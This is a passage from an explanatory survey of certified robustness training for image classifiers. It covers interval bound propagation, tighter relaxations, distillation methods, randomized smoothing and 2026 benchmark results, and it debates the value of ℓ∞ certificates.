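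IBP was the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem. This fits the results, but the relaxations also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause. To test continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In other versions, the extra width jumped up and down as the weights changed but never exceeded that amount, so these versions were tighter. At one setting, the steady version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%. The version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, and the one with the most reached 57.0%, with large differences between runs. The extra tightness helped when jumps were rare, but frequent jumps outweighed the benefit.

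Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. If a rough loss holds the tight relaxations back, smoothing the loss should help. They averaged it over small random changes to the weights. With a relaxation identical to CROWN, certified accuracy rose from 90.04% to 91.88%. With IBP, whose loss was already smooth, it fell from 91.23% to 90.46%. The order of the two methods reversed, as the explanation predicts, although the tight relaxation ended up only 0.65 points above IBP without smoothing.

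None of this explains why such a loose bound works at all. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this in networks without ReLUs, where the exact answer is easy to compute. With two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, the exact radius of the output and the radius from intervals are

$$|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon .$$

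The exact calculation lets weights of opposite sign cancel before it takes absolute values. For the example network without its ReLUs, the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as training shrinks the weights on $x_2$. Mao and colleagues observed the same effect in real ReLU networks, where IBP training brought the ratio close to 1 and training without intervals hardly changed it.

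They also showed that intervals can be exact in a two-layer network with no zero weights only if the signs in the product W₂W₁ follow a strict pattern. In a 10 by 10 product, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. This restriction reduces the range of functions the network can represent, which helps explain why IBP networks have low clean accuracy.

### Attacks return to the training loss

The next improvement came from using less of the certificate. A method called MTL-IBP trains on

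$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where the first term is the loss that an attack such as PGD finds. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), whose authors include Dvijotham and Stanforth from DeepMind's original team, introduced this loss and a close relative, CC-IBP, which mixes the margins instead of the losses. Another method, SABR, applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole allowed box.

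These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case, so Raghunathan and colleagues' objection to adversarial training applies to them too. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

The linear relaxations are still used in this verifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the usual practice of training with loose intervals and checking with tighter linear bounds. Current verifiers use a search called branch and bound. Like Ehlers's verifier, they split unstable ReLUs into active and inactive cases and bound each case with linear relaxations, until every case is safe or time runs out. Each split adds a condition such as $x_1+x_2\ge 0$, which the verifiers handle with Lagrange multipliers, the technique DeepMind's March 2018 paper was based on.

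Branch and bound search makes a large difference at small radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that it raised the certified accuracy of one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from 51.35%, with linear bounds alone, to 63.24%. At 8/255 the gain was less than one point.

The newest methods add distillation, the technique behind the defense that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, but for a different purpose. A student network learns from an adversarially trained teacher while also training on intervals. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image even when the student's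 input is an attacked version.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers now report results mostly on CIFAR-10 and on two reduced versions of ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Method | Date | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | June 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-Dist | February 2026 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
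| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | June 2026 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | June 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | June 2026 | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | February 2026 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

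Kaulen and colleagues got the retuned results by searching automatically for good settings for older methods. In October 2018, IBP had certified about 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, 32% at 8/255, and 6% of the reduced ImageNet images.

Progress has been substantial at the small radii and slight at 8/255. At 8/255, plain IBP with modern settings is half a point behind AD-CERT, a gap that Kaulen and colleagues treat as no larger than the variation between training runs. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. An earlier benchmark, *CTBENCH* (2024), found that newer methods lose much of their claimed advantage over older ones when the older ones are properly tuned. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, a retuned method from 2023 has a higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT.

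SortNet, which does best at 8/255, differs from an ordinary ReLU network in that its design prevents any class score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel. The margin can therefore rise by at most 2ε, and an image is safe if its margin is below −2ε. This resembles Stanford's original idea of limiting how fast the margin can change, but SortNet builds the limit into the architecture, so finding it doesn't require solving a semidefinite program. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

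Many of the published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their figures would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with settings chosen on separate images, the results were worse in nearly every case. *BernBRS* (November 2026), a paper on networks with polynomial activation functions, continues the practice by raising or lowering the training radius after each pass depending on the certified accuracy on 2,000 test images. Its certified loss is still cross-entropy on IBP's worst-case scores.

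### Certificates from random noise

The main rival to all four methods is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. Kolter had also co-written the original Carnegie Mellon paper. The method adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs a classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the condition for a certificate, which is that the winning class must have a probability above one half. If that probability is at least p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

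$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in straight-line distance can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Smoothing shares the main strength and the main limits of PixelDP, the earlier noise-based defense by Lecuyer and colleagues. It works on networks of almost any size, but its guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies and holds with high probability instead of certainty.

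At first, smoothing required a classifier trained on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, but later versions put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the method to a large pretrained ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. No interval method has come close to that scale. But the guarantee is much weaker when converted to an ℓ∞ box. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the largest box inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.16 has a radius of about 0.003, which is less than 1/255.

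Certificates without random sampling have recently reached a similar scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained ImageNet networks with one to two billion parameters. Like SortNet, these networks get their guarantee from a built-in limit: their outputs cannot change faster than their inputs.

### Is the ℓ∞ box worth certifying?

The main objection to this line of work is that a small ℓ∞ box is a poor model of real attacks, and that certifying robustness within it lowers accuracy too much. An attacker rarely has to keep every pixel of an image within 2/255 of its original value. They can rotate the picture, cover part of it, or take a different one, and the certificate applies to none of these. The Stanford group conceded much of this in 2018 when it called the box only a stand-in for imperceptible changes.

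The loss in accuracy is easy to measure because Melis and colleagues compared each certified network with its teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. The certified student had 53.69% and 36.69%, about 20 and 5 points lower. The verifier certified the student on 35.84% of the images, but it could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten, with 1,000 seconds for each. At 2/255 the loss of clean accuracy is about 9 points, and on MNIST it is less than one point.

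The best reply to the first part of the objection is that the box is sometimes exactly the right model. An aircraft collision-avoidance network, like the one Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex, receives measurements such as distance and speed. If each sensor has a known maximum error, the possible inputs fill a box, and a certificate covers all of them. But this reply is weak for photographs, which nearly all the benchmarks use.

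The loss of accuracy may come from the training methods and not from certification itself. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and others that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. So an accurate classifier that intervals can certify may well exist even for a task where current training fails to find one. But the proof does not show how to train such a network, and the results at 8/255 suggest that nobody has found a good way to do it with ReLU networks.
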